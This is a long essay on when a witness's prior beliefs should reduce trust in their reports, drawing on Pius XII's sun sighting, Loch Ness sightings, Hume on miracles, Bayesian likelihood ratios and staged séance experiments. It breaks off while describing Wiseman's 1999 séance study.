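# Believers as Witnesses: When a Prior Commitment Should Reduce Trust in What Someone Reports Seeing, Including Yourself

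## Why a witness's beliefs matter to what the witness reports

Testimony is a person's statement that something happened, made to people who did not see it. Courts, historians, doctors and scientists all depend on it, and they have many rules of thumb for weighing it. One old rule is to consider the witness's prior beliefs. When a devout person reports a miracle, or a researcher reports the result their own theory predicted, listeners often trust the report less because it fits so well with what the witness already believed. Whether they should, and by how much, is a general question about evidence that applies to political partisans and professional skeptics as much as to the religious.

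Pope Pius XII, for example, reported that on the afternoon of 30 October 1950 he looked up from his papers during a walk in the Vatican Gardens and saw the sun as a dull yellow globe with a bright ring around it. He said he could stare at it without discomfort, and that it turned and shifted from side to side. Two days later he proclaimed as Catholic dogma the Assumption, the teaching that God took Mary bodily into heaven. His pencil note about the sun, on the back of a used sheet of paper, came to light in his family's archive in 2008. Abouna's *Pius XII and Fatima, the secret of the “miracle of the sun”* (2017), an article on a Catholic news site, describes its tone as dry, almost like a legal note.

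Pius XII had reasons to welcome such a sight. He was devoted to Mary and was about to make the most important Marian decision of his reign. What he saw also matched what a crowd at Fátima in Portugal had reported in October 1917, that the sun spun and came closer. The crowd reported this on the day of the last of several apparitions of Mary to three shepherd children. The first apparition fell on 13 May 1917, the day Pius became an archbishop. In 1942, according to the University of Dayton's *Pope Pius XII and Mary*, he marked the 25th anniversary of Fátima by consecrating the world to Mary's Immaculate Heart.

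He also wrote in his note that he saw the same thing on 31 October, 1 November and 8 November. On other days he tried several times, at the same hour and in similar weather, but the sun dazzled him at once. If hoping to see the sun spin were enough to make him see it, those attempts should have worked too.

### Wanting and expecting

A person's *prior* is how probable they think something is before making an observation. A *commitment* is a belief that a person has a stake in keeping, for reasons of faith, identity, politics, reputation or livelihood. Pius XII had a very strong commitment, but his prior for seeing the sun spin on a given Monday afternoon may have been low, since he wrote that he had never seen such a thing before.

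A witness's expectations and desires can each distort a report. An *expectation effect* occurs when expecting something changes what a person sees, remembers or reports, whether or not they wanted it. *Motivated reasoning* occurs when wanting a conclusion to be true leads a person to favor it beyond what the evidence supports. Neither is lying, so a sincere witness can still give a false report.

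The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished the wish to be accurate, which generally makes people think harder, from the wish to reach a particular answer, which changes the memories and rules of inference they use. On her account, people who want a particular answer try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the answer only if they can find enough support for it. They don't notice that the wish has guided their search, so they feel objective.

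In a set of experiments, Kunda and colleagues led people to think that either extraversion or introversion was the more desirable trait. Those who came to value introversion recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. Extraverts who came to value introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as considerably more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. A wish can shift a judgment, but only as far as the person's knowledge allows. It can shift the judgment much further when the evidence is ambiguous, as with an odd-looking sun behind thin cloud, than when it is clear, as with a broken leg.

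Expectation can affect what people report seeing even when they don't care what they see. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed people playing cards for very short, gradually lengthening moments and asked what they saw. Some cards had the wrong color, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Viewers had no stake in the colors, but they often reported an ordinary card. Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist recognizing what past experience has taught them not to expect. That explanation is less secure than the experiment's fame suggests. FORRT's entry for the study in a database of replications lists one repeat, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. Horner and Tung wrote that their findings did not fit the idea of resistance.

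Outside the laboratory, expectations and wishes are usually hard to separate, because people tend to expect what they want. Kunda acknowledged this problem, which critics had raised in the 1970s when they pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem likelier. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the problem as unsolved. They describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the two influences by asking participants whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. But Hutmacher and colleagues note that a person may think a policy works because they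 support it, so asking two questions does not entirely separate the two causes.

### From the event to the report

Several steps lie between an event and a report of it that reaches the public, and a belief can act at each of them.

A witness's beliefs first affect what the witness pays attention to. In 1960 the British aeronautical engineer Tim Dinsdale read a magazine article titled "The Day I Saw the Loch Ness Monster", became almost convinced that the animal existed, and went to Scotland to look for it. According to Tetrapod Zoology's *Books on the Loch Ness Monster 3*, a zoologist's review of a biography of Dinsdale, he mistook a floating tree trunk for the monster on his first day at the loch. On his last day he filmed a humped object that reminded him of the back of an African buffalo but was actually a boat. Someone with no interest in the monster would not have spent those days watching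 the water, and would have had far fewer chances to mistake a boat for an animal. They would also have been less likely to see a real monster if there had been one, so a believer's extra attention is not purely a source of error.

Perception and interpretation come next, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. Dinsdale may have seen a hump, or he may have seen a dark shape and judged it to be a hump. Shine (2025), a veteran investigator of the loch, identifies the object as a 15-foot dinghy of a kind used for salmon fishing, heading away from the camera. Shine says in *Methods in Madness with Adrian Shine* that in most sightings, something unfamiliar catches the witness's attention because it resembles an animal, and a longer look may then show what it really is. A person who already believes in the monster has less reason to take the longer look. Dinsdale did try to check himself by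 filming a boat for comparison, but it had a white hull and he filmed it at a different time of day, in different light.

Beliefs may also affect what a witness remembers, though the evidence for this is weaker than one might guess. A meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) cited by Hutmacher and colleagues found that people remember information better when it suits their preferences. The average effect was small, and results varied considerably across studies. People sometimes have good reason to remember an unwelcome fact, for example so that they can prepare an answer to it.

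A witness must also decide whether to report a sighting, and a stake gives the witness a reason to speak that expectation alone does not. Pius XII did not behave like someone eager to publicize a sign from heaven. He told a few intimates and perhaps four or five cardinals about his sighting. When one of the cardinals, Federico Tedeschini, asked permission to mention it in a homily at Fátima, the pope first told him to leave it out, but then gave way and supplied more details.

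Other people then retold the report. Time magazine reported that Tedeschini told the pilgrims the vision came on three successive days, but the pope's note lists four days, the last a week after the others. Journalists also disagree about the note's contents. The Abouna article stresses that Pius XII never speaks of a "miracle" and offers no interpretation. The Boston Pilot's *Pius XII saw 'Miracle of the Sun'*, a news agency's story in a Catholic newspaper, quotes him as writing that he had seen "the 'miracle of the sun'" and adds that he took it as confirming his plan to declare the dogma. Both accounts are sympathetic to him, but they disagree about whether he interpreted what he saw, which is where his beliefs would show.

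Finally, people pass on only some reports. A cardinal has no occasion to tell pilgrims about the days when the pope looked up and the sun merely dazzled him. Pius XII wrote those days down, but few witnesses keep such a record. This selection would happen even if every witness were careful and honest, because it depends on the audience's beliefs and tastes.

### Hume on believing witnesses

The best-known source for these suspicions is the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he gave two arguments against miracle reports, which readers often mistake for one.

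We trust testimony because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts, so a report deserves as much trust as experience of that kind of report supports. Trust falls when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few or of doubtful character, or when they have what Hume called "an interest in what they affirm". It also falls as the event becomes more unusual. A miracle, which Hume defined as a violation of a law of nature, has uniform experience against it. If someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume would ask whether it is more probable that this happened or that the person should "either deceive or be deceived". This argument relies on the listener's prior beliefs, so it would apply just as well to a witness with no religion. Rossi (2021), in *UFOs and Hume on Miracles*, uses it this way, arguing that testimony cannot establish the existence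 of craft that really break the laws of physics, without discussing whether the witnesses believe in aliens.

Hume did not turn to the psychology of the witness until the second part of the chapter. He observed that wonder is pleasant, so people lean toward believing whatever produces it, and even those who do not believe a marvelous story enjoy passing it on. He compared this to gossip in country towns, where neighbors say that two young people of equal rank will marry once they have met twice. He thought religion made matters worse. An enthusiast (in the language of the time, someone who believes that God inspires them directly) may "imagine he sees what has no reality". Another believer may "know his narrative to be false, and yet persevere in it" for the good of the cause. Vanity and self-interest can also motivate false reports. Hume also saw that the same person can move from honest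 error to fraud, since a man who has sincerely "made a convert of himself" may later think a pious fraud justified.

Hume came closest to stating a rule when he wrote that the wise give only "a very academic faith", meaning a skeptical one, to any report that "favours the passion of the reporter". He applied this beyond religion, to cases such as reports that flatter the reporter's country or family, and he quoted Francis Bacon's similar warning about writers on alchemy.

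Hume's own examples show how little his conclusion depends on this rule. In the cathedral at Saragossa, Cardinal de Retz met a doorkeeper who was said to have lacked a leg for seven years and regained it by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The cardinal saw only a man with two legs and relied on devout townspeople for the claim that one had been missing. He resembles a *reluctant witness*, someone who reports an event that goes against what they expected or wanted, only in that he did not believe the story he passed on. Hume thought the cures claimed at the tomb of the Abbé Paris, a French holy man, were even better attested, since the Jesuits, who were learned and hostile, had never managed to refute them clearly. He rejected these too, because of the "absolute impossibility or miraculous nature" of the events. That rejection rests entirely on his general case against miracles, and someone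 who finds that case too sweeping can still accept what he says about believing witnesses.

The strength of that second case depends on facts Hume did not have. He asserted that falsehood is more common in testimony about religious miracles than about anything else, and proposed "never to lend any attention to it", but he supported the assertion with anecdotes and no counts. By his own standard, we learn from experience how reliable a class of witnesses is, and a person who resolves never to look cannot learn it. A skeptic's prior beliefs also affect what evidence survives. Hume himself remarked that the learned usually ignore a new religion as beneath their notice, and that by the time they want to investigate, the records and witnesses are gone.

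### The principle and an obvious difficulty

In its usual modern form, the principle is that a listener should *discount* a witness, that is, give the report less weight as evidence, when the witness's prior beliefs predict the reported observation. This version is about expectations, whereas Hume wrote about passions, so it covers people with nothing at stake, like the viewers of the playing cards. Taken literally, it does not apply to a witness who badly wants to see something but does not expect to, which may describe Pius XII on the first of his four days.

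The principle also applies to me, so if I expected to see something and then saw it, I should trust my own eyes less than I otherwise would. Few people find this natural. A man named Boyd helped to expose the most famous photograph of the Loch Ness Monster as a hoax, but he still believed in the animal because he was sure he had seen it himself. "I trust my eyesight", he told NOVA, the American documentary series, adding that he used to teach people how to observe. Such training may not be much protection against bias. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, points to research in which expert scientists judged evidence partly by whether they liked the conclusion it supported, and warns that people may notice this habit only in those who disagree with them. Someone judging their own sighting can rule out a deliberate lie, but not bias in attention, perception, interpretation or memory, which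 is the hardest kind to notice in oneself. Some philosophers reply that people may trust how things seem to them until they have a specific reason for doubt.

Good observers also expect what they see. ABC News' *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026) reported that millions of people gathered in Spanish cities and towns in August 2026 to watch an eclipse that astronomers had predicted long in advance. An astronomer in the crowd who reported that the sun went dark would have been almost certain beforehand that it would, and probably keen to see it. That is no reason to trust the report less. If a strong prior were enough to discredit a witness, knowledge would count against the astronomer, and we would have to put more trust in a tourist who didn't know an eclipse was coming.

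The astronomer's report is credible because, if the sun had stayed bright, the astronomer would have said so, and so would everyone else in the square. A believer's strong prior should therefore reduce our trust only so far as it makes them more likely to give the same report when nothing has happened. That probability was evidently high for Dinsdale, who reported a monster on his first day after seeing a tree trunk. It is harder to judge for Pius XII. He had expectations about what he would see, and nobody in the gardens could contradict him, but he also wrote that the sun looked ordinary on the days when it did.

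## How much a report is worth when the witness expected it

Probability theory has a rule for how far a report should move the person who hears it. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that an event happened with the probability that it did not, so a probability of 80 percent is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

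odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the event happened, divided by the probability of the same report if it did not. The second probability is the witness's *false-report rate*. A ratio of 1 leaves the listener's opinion unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the event.

In an example by the philosopher Martin Smith on OUPblog, a stranger has paid for Smith's parking, and a shopkeeper who saw it says the stranger wore glasses. Only 1 percent of people in the town wear glasses, so before the report the odds that the stranger wore them are 1 to 99. The shopkeeper would certainly report glasses if the stranger wore them, and has a 2 percent chance of reporting them by mistake if the stranger didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.02, or 50, which raises the odds to about 1 to 2. The report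 makes it much more probable that the stranger wore glasses, but still less likely than not.

The rule uses the listener's prior odds, not the witness's, so the witness's prior can weaken a report only by changing one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. With invented numbers for the earlier examples, the astronomer at the eclipse would almost certainly report darkness if it came, and perhaps once in 100,000 times if it did not. The ratio is about 100,000. An eager monster hunter might report a monster on nine days out of ten if one surfaced, and on three days out of ten if there were only logs and boats. That ratio is 3. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), a physicist's introduction to this kind of reasoning, makes the related point that facts alone should not change our beliefs, and that we also have to consider how we learned them.

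An expectation can make a report better evidence. A birdwatcher who knows a rare warbler nests in a wood may notice it eight times in ten when it is there, while a casual walker would notice it once in ten. The birdwatcher's sighting is then better evidence than the walker's, unless the birdwatcher also makes at least eight times as many false reports as the walker.

A stake in the outcome can make a witness's report much less reliable even if the witness lies no more often overall. Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, imagined someone drawing one number from an urn that holds a thousand. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces number 79. If another number was drawn, a witness with no favorite would falsely announce 79 only about once in 10,000 times, because a lie could name any of 999 wrong numbers. The likelihood ratio is about 9,000, and the probability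 that 79 really came up is 9/10. But if the witness has bet on 79, and so names it in one lie out of nine, the ratio drops to 81 and the probability to 9/120, or 7.5 percent. A listener who checked the witness's general record for honesty would miss the problem, because the witness still lies only one time in ten but names 79 in far more of those lies.

Laplace noticed that the bet also makes the witness more likely to announce 79 when it really is drawn. This adds little to the report's value, because that probability was already 9/10 and cannot rise above 1, whereas the probability of falsely announcing 79 started near zero and could rise much further.

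### A witness who misreads the evidence

Laplace's witness lies, whereas *First Impressions Matter*, by the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999), models a sincere person who misreads what they see. The person wants to know which of two hypotheses is true and receives a series of signals, each with the same probability of pointing to the truth. Once the person leans toward one hypothesis, they misread each signal against it as support with probability q. They always read favorable signals correctly, and they don't know that they misread any.

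Suppose each signal is 80 percent accurate, and a person who already believes an event happened misreads half of the unfavorable signals as favorable (q = 0.5). If the event happened, 80 percent of the signals are favorable and the person misreads half of the other 20 percent, so 90 percent of their reports are favorable. If it did not happen, 20 percent of the signals are favorable and the person misreads half of the other 80 percent, so 60 percent of their reports are favorable. The likelihood ratio of a favorable report from this person is therefore 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, compared with 0.8/0.2, or 4, for an unbiased person. The *discount* for this person's belief is the drop from 4 to 1.5.

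The person's contrary reports are as strong as evidence as an unbiased person's. The person reports contrary evidence 10 percent of the time if the event happened and 40 percent of the time if it did not, so a contrary report favors "it did not happen" by 4 to 1. The bias makes contrary reports rarer but never creates one. If q is 1, the person reports favorable evidence whatever happens, so the report provides no evidence about whether the event happened.

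A skeptic in this model is someone who starts out leaning the other way. The same arithmetic then applies with the two kinds of report exchanged:

| Witness (signals 80 percent accurate) | Weight of "it happened" | Weight of "nothing happened" |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 to 1 for the event | 4 to 1 against it |
| Believer, q = 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against |
| Skeptic, q = 0.5 | 4 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 against |
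| Believer, q = 1 | 1 to 1 (worthless) | never reported |

The table shows why a reluctant witness counts for more than a willing one. It also shows that if a debunker and a believer are equally prone to misreading what they see in a haunted house, the debunker's report that nothing happened deserves the same discount as the believer's report of a ghost. A believer's report that nothing happened is better evidence against the ghost than the same report from a debunker.

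In this model, though, a reluctant witness's report is worth no more than a neutral witness's. It would be worth more only if the reluctant witness were harder to convince, for example by insisting on a second look before saying anything. Some skeptics probably do this, but a person can be a skeptic without doing it. People also have a motive to exaggerate their former doubts, since "I didn't believe in it either" makes a story more persuasive.

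It also matters when the witness came to believe. Suppose two people each report five signals, three for the event and two against, and each, unaware of any bias, puts the odds that it happened at 4 to 1. The first has believed all along, having read the first three signals as favorable and the last two as contrary. Using Rabin and Schrag's formulas with the same numbers as before, an outsider who knows this should put the odds at about 0.56 to 1, slightly against the event, because two of the three favorable readings came after the person had begun to lean that way and so multiply the odds by only 1.5 each. The second is a convert, who read the first two signals as contrary and the next three as favorable. Here the outsider should be more confident than the convert and put the odds at almost 11 to 1, because the second contrary reading came after the convert had begun to doubt and counts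 for little, while all three favorable readings count in full.

Rabin and Schrag mention a possible exception. People who change their minds may go back over the old evidence and decide that the signs were there all along, in which case their judgment is biased too.

More evidence does not always correct the error. With the same numbers, someone who starts undecided has about a 9 percent chance of becoming ever more certain of the wrong hypothesis, however many signals arrive. If q were below 0.375, enough signals would always lead them to the correct hypothesis.

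We don't know how often a real witness misreads evidence that conflicts with their expectations. Rabin and Schrag cite a 1983 experiment to show that such misreading happens at all. In it, Darley and Gross asked 70 undergraduates to judge a nine-year-old girl's schoolwork. Students who had seen her in an apparently poor neighborhood put her reading at grade level 3.90 on average, and those who had seen her in a well-off one put it at 4.29. Other students also watched a video of her answering questions, some correctly and some not. The video was the same whichever neighborhood they had seen, but their estimates were further apart, at 3.71 and 4.67. The students had nothing to gain, so this is an expectation effect and not motivated reasoning.

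However, Rabin and Schrag also cite Keren, who noted that this bias was absent from simple visual judgments and concluded that it depends on a need for interpretation. If that is right, q could be close to zero for reports of whether a lamp came on and much higher for reports of whether a distant light moved intelligently. Researchers could test this by staging an event and comparing the reports with what happened, as they have done with séances.

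### Counting a belief twice

A witness who says "I saw the monster" is reporting a conclusion, based on both what they saw and how likely they already thought they were to see a monster. A listener who treats the report as pure observation will count the witness's prior belief as evidence.

Suppose a witness thought the odds were 3 to 1 in favor of a monster in the lake, then saw a hump in the water and raised them to 9 to 1. The sighting multiplied the odds by 3, so a friend who also started at 3 to 1 should end at 9 to 1. If the friend instead treats the witness's 9 to 1 as the weight of the sighting and multiplies by 9, the friend ends at 27 to 1, having counted the same prior belief twice. Two believers who keep updating on each other this way can become nearly certain without any new sightings.

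The remedy is to divide the witness's final odds by their initial odds. A skeptic who put the odds of a monster at 1 to 1,000 before seeing the hump and at 1 to 10 afterward still thinks there is probably no monster. But the sighting multiplied the skeptic's odds by 100, which makes it much stronger evidence than the believer's sighting.

Few people can state their odds before and after, so it is easier to ask what the thing looked like. A listener learns more from Pius XII's description of a dull yellow globe with a bright ring than from the words "miracle of the sun". Even a careful description may contain some interpretation.

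People make this mistake with their own evidence too. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who reads an unclear exam answer in the light of what they already know about the student. This is reasonable, but it is a mistake to then treat the grade as further evidence of the student's ability, because the grade partly reflects the teacher's existing opinion. Rabin and Schrag also retell a story by the philosopher Karl Popper, who described a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler at once explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted the earlier cases by his theory and then counted them as support for it.

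### Witnesses who share a source or an expectation

If witnesses err independently, a listener can multiply their likelihood ratios, so many weak witnesses can together provide strong evidence. If the odds against an event are a million to one, ten independent witnesses with a ratio of 4 would make it slightly more likely than not, and so would 35 of the believers with a ratio of 1.5. *Hume's Abject Failure* (Earman 2000), a philosopher of science's attack on Hume's chapter on miracles, emphasizes that such witnesses only have to be more likely to report the event when it happens than when it does not, even if they are not reliable in the ordinary sense.

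Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when their reports are independent. In another of Laplace's examples, two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. If they have no secret agreement, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 2,080, because two liars would rarely pick the same false number. If they had agreed in advance which number to give when lying, the chance would be 1 in 22.

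Sincere witnesses can also depend on each other. They may have read the same newspaper story, talked on the way home, or all looked at the same boat in the same bad light. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some shared cause would have led everyone present to report the event even if it had not happened. Then their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however many witnesses there are. Earman makes this kind of argument about people who say that aliens abducted them, treating the similarity between their drawings of their captors as evidence of the influence of television and other media.

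A shared expectation is harder to judge than a shared source. If we knew how prone each believer was to misread the evidence, and their errors were independent, we could discount each report and multiply the results. Usually we don't know, so each new report from a crowd of believers may be evidence that the event happened, or only that everyone in such a crowd would report it. Reports from a few people in the crowd who expected nothing can be stronger evidence than a thousand more from people who expected a sign, which is why writers on Fátima pay so much attention to the hostile observers there.

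Repeating a report adds no evidence, though it can seem to. In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) modeled someone who gives a source a 60 percent chance of being trustworthy and hears from it repeatedly. Each report fits better with the view that the source is trustworthy, so the person's trust rises to 86 percent, then 96, then 99. Asher and Hunter note that this can happen even if the later reports only repeat the earlier ones. A repeated report should have a likelihood ratio of 1, since the source would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

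### Testimony to very improbable events

Hume held that the more unusual an event is, the less a report of it is worth. Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes' essay published after Bayes died, objected that people believe reports of very improbable things every day. For example, readers believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number, although the odds against that number were enormous. Price argued that if a witness is right nine times in ten and has no wish to deceive, the reported event is 90 percent likely, however improbable it was beforehand.

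Laplace's calculation for number 79 agrees with Price, as long as the witness has no stake. Laplace then changed the example to an urn with 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces that the white ball was drawn. A false report in the first example could have named any of 999 numbers, but the only false report about a black ball is that it was white, so the false-report rate is one in ten and the likelihood ratio is only 9. The probability that the ball was white is 9/1008, or less than 1 percent, and with a million balls it would be about 9 in a million.

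Earman uses the two examples to argue that Price was right about the lottery and that Hume's principle holds for the urn. Price was wrong to think that only an intention to deceive could make the two cases differ, since an honest witness who misperceives colors one time in ten gives the same result as a liar. Earman thinks a miracle report might resemble either case, depending on the details. If a report of a man walking on a lake is false, the lake might have been empty or the man might have been on hidden wires, and these would look different to a witness.

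A witness's beliefs help determine which case applies. Someone with no expectation who misjudges an odd light in the sky might call it a plane, a planet, a balloon or a flare, so each of these errors is rare. Someone waiting for a sign from Mary or a visitor from space is likely to make the same error each time. The errors are then concentrated in one report, as in the urn, and that is the report the listener has to evaluate.

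This also limits an argument by Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*. Palonen points out that our evidence for the ordinary course of nature is itself mostly testimony. If a great many people agree that every ball so far was black, they must be quite reliable, and this should raise our trust in the one person who reports a white ball. In Palonen's model, that single report brings the probability of a white ball to about 0.5. Three earlier reports of white balls that turned out to be false would reduce it only to about 0.2. This is a good argument against rejecting every anomalous result in physics, but it assumes that people mistake black for white as often as white for black. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a believer with q of 0.5 wrongly reports the event 60 percent of the time when it did not happen, and wrongly denies it only 10 percent of the time when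 it did.

Earman's main complaint against Hume is that he sometimes wrote as if uniform experience proved a law of nature with certainty. If that meant a probability of 1, no evidence could ever count against the law, and scientists would have to stop looking for exceptions. Physicists have never seen a proton decay, but they still run experiments to find out whether protons do. If the probability is even slightly less than 1, a sufficiently reliable witness could in principle make a miracle credible. For any fallible witness, some story is too improbable to believe on that person's word alone, but a more reliable witness might make the same story credible.

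I think Earman is right about this, but it does little to support actual miracle reports. Laplace, who sided with Hume on extraordinary events, wrote that if we saw a hundred thrown dice all land on the same face, we should believe our own eyes only after examining the circumstances carefully and asking others what they saw. Earman also doubts that people at a faith-healing meeting are any more likely to report a cure when one occurs than when none does. Unlike Hume, he presents this as a personal opinion that only detailed investigation could confirm.

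Smith draws a different lesson from the shopkeeper. He would believe that the stranger wore glasses even though the odds are 2 to 1 against it, because a false report would need a special explanation, such as a hallucination or memory lapse, and a stranger with glasses would not. Readers replied that being polite to a witness is different from rationally believing them. Even if Smith is right, his argument gives little support to a committed witness, since the commitment may explain a false report.

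In another defense of Hume, the philosopher Robert Fogelin imagined a man named Henry who keeps telling his friends about chance meetings with celebrities until they stop believing any of it. Fogelin concluded that when a story is improbable enough, we should lower our opinion of the witness and dismiss the story, and that this applies at least as much to miracles. Lydia McGrew replied with a calculation in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*. Each meeting has a prior probability of 1 percent, as does Henry's being an extravagant liar. The probability that Henry tells a given story is 80 percent if it is true or he is a liar, and zero otherwise. After one story, the meeting and the lie each have a probability of just over 50 percent. After two, the probability that Henry is a liar is about 99 percent, and the probability of each meeting has fallen to about 2 percent. After three,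 the stories barely raise the probability of any meeting above its prior.

Henry loses his credibility because a habit of lying would explain all his stories, while each meeting would explain only one. A single report of a miracle is not a series of stories like Henry's, so McGrew is right that Fogelin's example cannot discredit it. Fogelin is also right that one improbable story can damage a witness's credibility, since Henry's first story raised the probability that he is a liar from 1 percent to about 50. But it raised the probability of the meeting just as much. Repeated sightings of one monster differ from Henry's stories because a real monster would explain them all, as would a habit of mistaking boats for monsters. We therefore cannot tell from the number of sightings alone which explanation is right.

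A source can also lose credibility because earlier stories of the same kind turned out to be false. *Sometimes more testimony is worse*, a blog post about miracle claims, models this by raising the false-report rate each time someone debunks a claim. In the model, the first claims make a miracle more probable, but later ones lower the probability back toward where it started. The model treats all the claims as coming from one source. That is fair when the same insider promises revelations year after year, but a new witness who has never met the earlier ones should not automatically be judged by their record. A listener has to decide which past witnesses the new one resembles and needs to know how often they were wrong.

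## Staged séances, where what happened is known

Nobody can check what the sun was doing over the Vatican Gardens, so we can only guess how likely Pius XII was to report a spinning sun when there wasn't one. In a faked séance, the experimenters decide which objects will move, so they can compare people's reports with what happened. If a table never moves, the share of people who report that it did is the false-report rate for those people in that room. By asking beforehand who believes in the paranormal, the experimenters can also measure how much difference belief makes.

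### Davey's slates

At a séance, "sitters" gather around a medium, a person supposed to be in touch with the dead. Many mediums of the 1880s specialized in slate-writing, in which messages appeared on school slates that nobody seemed to have touched. In 1884 an Englishman named S. J. Davey attended a slate-writing séance with the medium William Eglinton and came away convinced. That September Davey held two slates together at home and found "Beware" written on one of them. He was sure he had examined them thoroughly beforehand, and took the first train to London to show a friend. Other friends had written the word as a hoax, and Davey later accepted that he had not examined the slates as he remembered doing.

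Davey then learned to do the tricks himself and gave sittings to people who did not know they were watching a conjurer. He often told them that spirits were not responsible, and usually invited them to work out for themselves what the cause was, including whether it was trickery. Richard Hodgson, an investigator for the Society for Psychical Research, picked many of the sitters, watched Davey's hands at some of the sittings, and urged all the sitters to write an account as soon as possible. Davey and Hodgson published the accounts in 1887, with notes on what had really happened.

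The sitters tended to leave out the steps that made the tricks work. Miss Symons wrote that her companion, Mrs. Sidgwick, took a book at random from the shelves and words from it appeared inside a locked slate. The trick depended on steering Mrs. Sidgwick to a particular book. According to Hodgson's *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace* (1893), she took the wrong book several times, and finally took the right one because she could see that Davey wanted her to. Miss Symons mentioned none of this, and without it the result looks impossible. Another sitter was "perfectly confident" that her hand had never left the slates, but Hodgson knew that it had.

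Hodgson thought witnesses' mistakes came more from memory than from eyesight. He had watched a juggler in India make coins jump about on the ground, including one that belonged to an army officer. At dinner the officer insisted that he had put the coin down himself, but the juggler had taken it from his fingers as he stooped and placed it where the trick required. Hodgson thought the officer had probably noticed this at the time but later remembered what he had meant to do instead of what had happened.

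Davey's most dramatic sitting took place in the dark in October 1886. Three sitters wrote that they had searched the room and that the door was locked and sealed with paper. They reported that while two of them held Davey's hands, a woman's head appeared, followed by a bearded man in a turban, who floated about and left through the ceiling with a scraping noise. The man was Davey's friend Munro. The Skeptic's *Is believing seeing?* describes how he crept in after the lights went out, lit his face with a weak phosphorescent light, stood on the back of Davey's chair, and put the light out when it reached the ceiling. The close agreement among the three accounts adds little evidence because the same trick fooled all three sitters.

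Hodgson believed that committed spiritualists made the worst witnesses. At another medium's séance he had seen a cabinet door close on the robe of a "spirit", and most people there saw someone pull the cloth inside. One believer sincerely maintained that the cloth had melted away. But Hodgson and Davey did not count errors separately for believers and doubters, so their sittings show that intelligent people misdescribe tricks, but not how much belief contributes to the errors.

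Alfred Russel Wallace, the spiritualist who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was not persuaded. In *The Late Mr. S. J. Davey's Experiments*, Wallace (1893) listed nine differences between Davey's sittings and his own with professional mediums. For example, Davey left the room and kept a duster on the table that helped him hide and switch slates. Wallace recalled that his mediums did neither. Hodgson replied that Davey's sitters had misdescribed seven of the nine points, including these two, so Wallace's recollections could not settle what his mediums had done.

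Wallace also complained, more reasonably, that Davey had refused to perform for experienced spiritualists, who might have noticed the difference. But he thought Davey probably had some real mediumistic power, and he supposed that the figures in the dark were genuine because the door had been sealed. Since he treated successful fakes as possibly genuine, he could not use them to find out how often witnesses are wrong.

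### A table that stayed on the floor

Psychologists have since measured these errors. *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room* (Wiseman, Greening and Smith, 2003) describes two experiments at conventions of the Fortean Times, a magazine about strange phenomena. The first, in 1996, consisted of eight séances attended by 152 people. Before each one, the sitters rated, from 1 to 7, their belief that paranormal phenomena sometimes occur at séances. They then joined hands in the dark around a small table holding a bell, a ball and a maraca, all coated in luminous paint.

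An actor asked the sitters to move the objects with their minds. A hidden assistant with a long stick rolled the maraca off the table and lifted the ball, so the sitters had seen two apparent successes before the test began. The actor then asked them to move the bell, which stayed still, and he said nothing about it moving. Finally he asked them to move the table. It also stayed still, but he said things like "That's good, the table's lifting up now." An infrared camera confirmed that neither the table nor the bell moved at any of the séances.

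Two weeks later the researchers mailed out questionnaires, and 110 people returned them. Of these, 31 percent reported that the table had moved and 10 percent that the bell had. Wiseman and colleagues concluded that believers were more susceptible to the actor's suggestion than disbelievers. However, 36 percent of believers and 33 percent of disbelievers reported that the table moved, a difference of about one person in a group of that size. The uncertain group did best, with 23 percent reporting that the table moved.

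The groups differed more in how many correctly said that the table had not moved. Among disbelievers 51 percent did, compared with 31 percent of both believers and the uncertain group. A third of believers said they were unsure, as did 46 percent of the uncertain group and 15 percent of disbelievers. In this experiment, belief made people less willing to rule out the movement but hardly more likely to report it.

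The second experiment, in 1999, tested whether suggestion could make people miss real movement as well as report false movement. Wiseman played the medium himself and told sitters that a motionless bell was moving. He also told them that a slate was not moving ("it's not working, not to worry") while an assistant moved it about two inches. He made no suggestion about two comparison objects, a tambourine that stayed still and a candlestick that moved the same distance as the slate. After exclusions, 100 questionnaires remained.

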